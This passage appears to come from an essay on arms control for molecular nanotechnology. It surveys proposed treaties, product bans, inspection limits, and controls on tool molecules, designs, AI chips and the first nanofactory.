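Howard, the editor of a disarmament journal, sketched two versions of an "Inner Space Treaty" in 2002. The first, which closely follows the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, would ban nanotechnological weapons, make governments responsible for what their companies did, and open all nanotechnology facilities to inspectors from other member states. The second would ban atomic and molecular engineering altogether, leaving the nanoscale world as a kind of wilderness.

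Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction* replied that the total ban, if anyone could enforce it, would halt almost all scientific and technological progress. This is fair, since much of modern chemistry, medicine and electronics works at that scale. The first version is more practical, but it requires inspectors to give reasonable notice, and the owner of a factory the size of a microwave oven could move it before they arrived. Howard acknowledges that nobody had worked out how to verify the purpose of research or reconcile inspections with commercial secrecy.

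In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, Altmann (2005) mostly proposed restricting products. He recommended limits in seven areas, including bans on metal-free small arms and uncrewed armed vehicles. He would also ban nearly all mobile artificial devices below a size limit, to be set between 20 and 50 centimetres, with exceptions for uses such as surgery. Inspectors could check compliance with most of these rules visually, sometimes with a microscope.

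Altmann admits that a rule requiring a human to make the decision to fire could not be verified. The owner could easily change the weapon's software afterwards, and inspecting it would be too intrusive for states to accept. The same difficulty applies to a nanofactory restricted only by software, because inspectors might find it locked without knowing what it would build the next day.

In a lecture summary, Altmann expects much greater dangers from molecular assemblers than from other military nanotechnology. Altmann's 2005 report concludes that preventing misuse in the long term will take very intensive inspection rights and criminal law that works internationally. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) likewise calls for a global regulator covering genetic, molecular and information technologies. States have never given an international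 body powers this broad over ordinary industry.

Jacobstein doubts that arms-control treaties suit a general manufacturing technology. He says nuclear agreements have partly succeeded, but the raw materials for nuclear weapons are hard to get, whereas nanofactories could use carbon. A ban that was 99.99% effective might leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. This is a good argument against relying on a ban alone, but a weaker one against having a ban at all, because a ban could still delay the first machine and give inspectors a legal right to look for it.

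### What else governments could control

Early molecular machines would depend on special tool molecules like CBN's, which skilled chemists have to make. Governments could monitor sales of these molecules and their ingredients, as they already do for chemicals that can be used to make chemical weapons. This control would weaken as machines became able to make and reload their own tools, and a mature nanofactory running on propane would leave governments very little to monitor.

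Designs could stay scarce for longer. The complete plans for a nanofactory would be far more complicated than those for a plastic pistol, and a secretive developer might protect them for years. But a leak couldn't be undone, and secrecy would also fail if an AI system could work out the design independently.

Developers could train AI systems to refuse such work and limit access to the most capable ones. As long as training a powerful AI takes thousands of scarce chips, governments can identify most of the developers they need to regulate. But one unrestricted fabricator that could make those chips would undermine this control too. Its owner could make chips, run an AI on them, and have the AI design whatever the fabricator still lacked.

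The first nanofactory is therefore the most important thing to control. If it can make only nanofactories with the restrictions its builders choose, and each copy is limited in the same way, all its descendants will be restricted. This works only if nobody else builds an unrestricted one, which is why Drexler thinks nations should develop the technology openly and together. Phoenix prefers development by a loose community of hobbyists and academics, which would make it much harder to agree on restrictions because several groups might finish at about the same time.

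Ordinary factories that copy themselves would be easier to restrict. A closed system would probably fill an industrial district, so its owner would need land, a large power supply and permission to build. The broadcast architecture would also suit robots controlled by AI in a distant data centre, since they would stop when the data centre cut them off. Governments could use these controls against companies and small groups, but a state with its own data centres could exempt itself.
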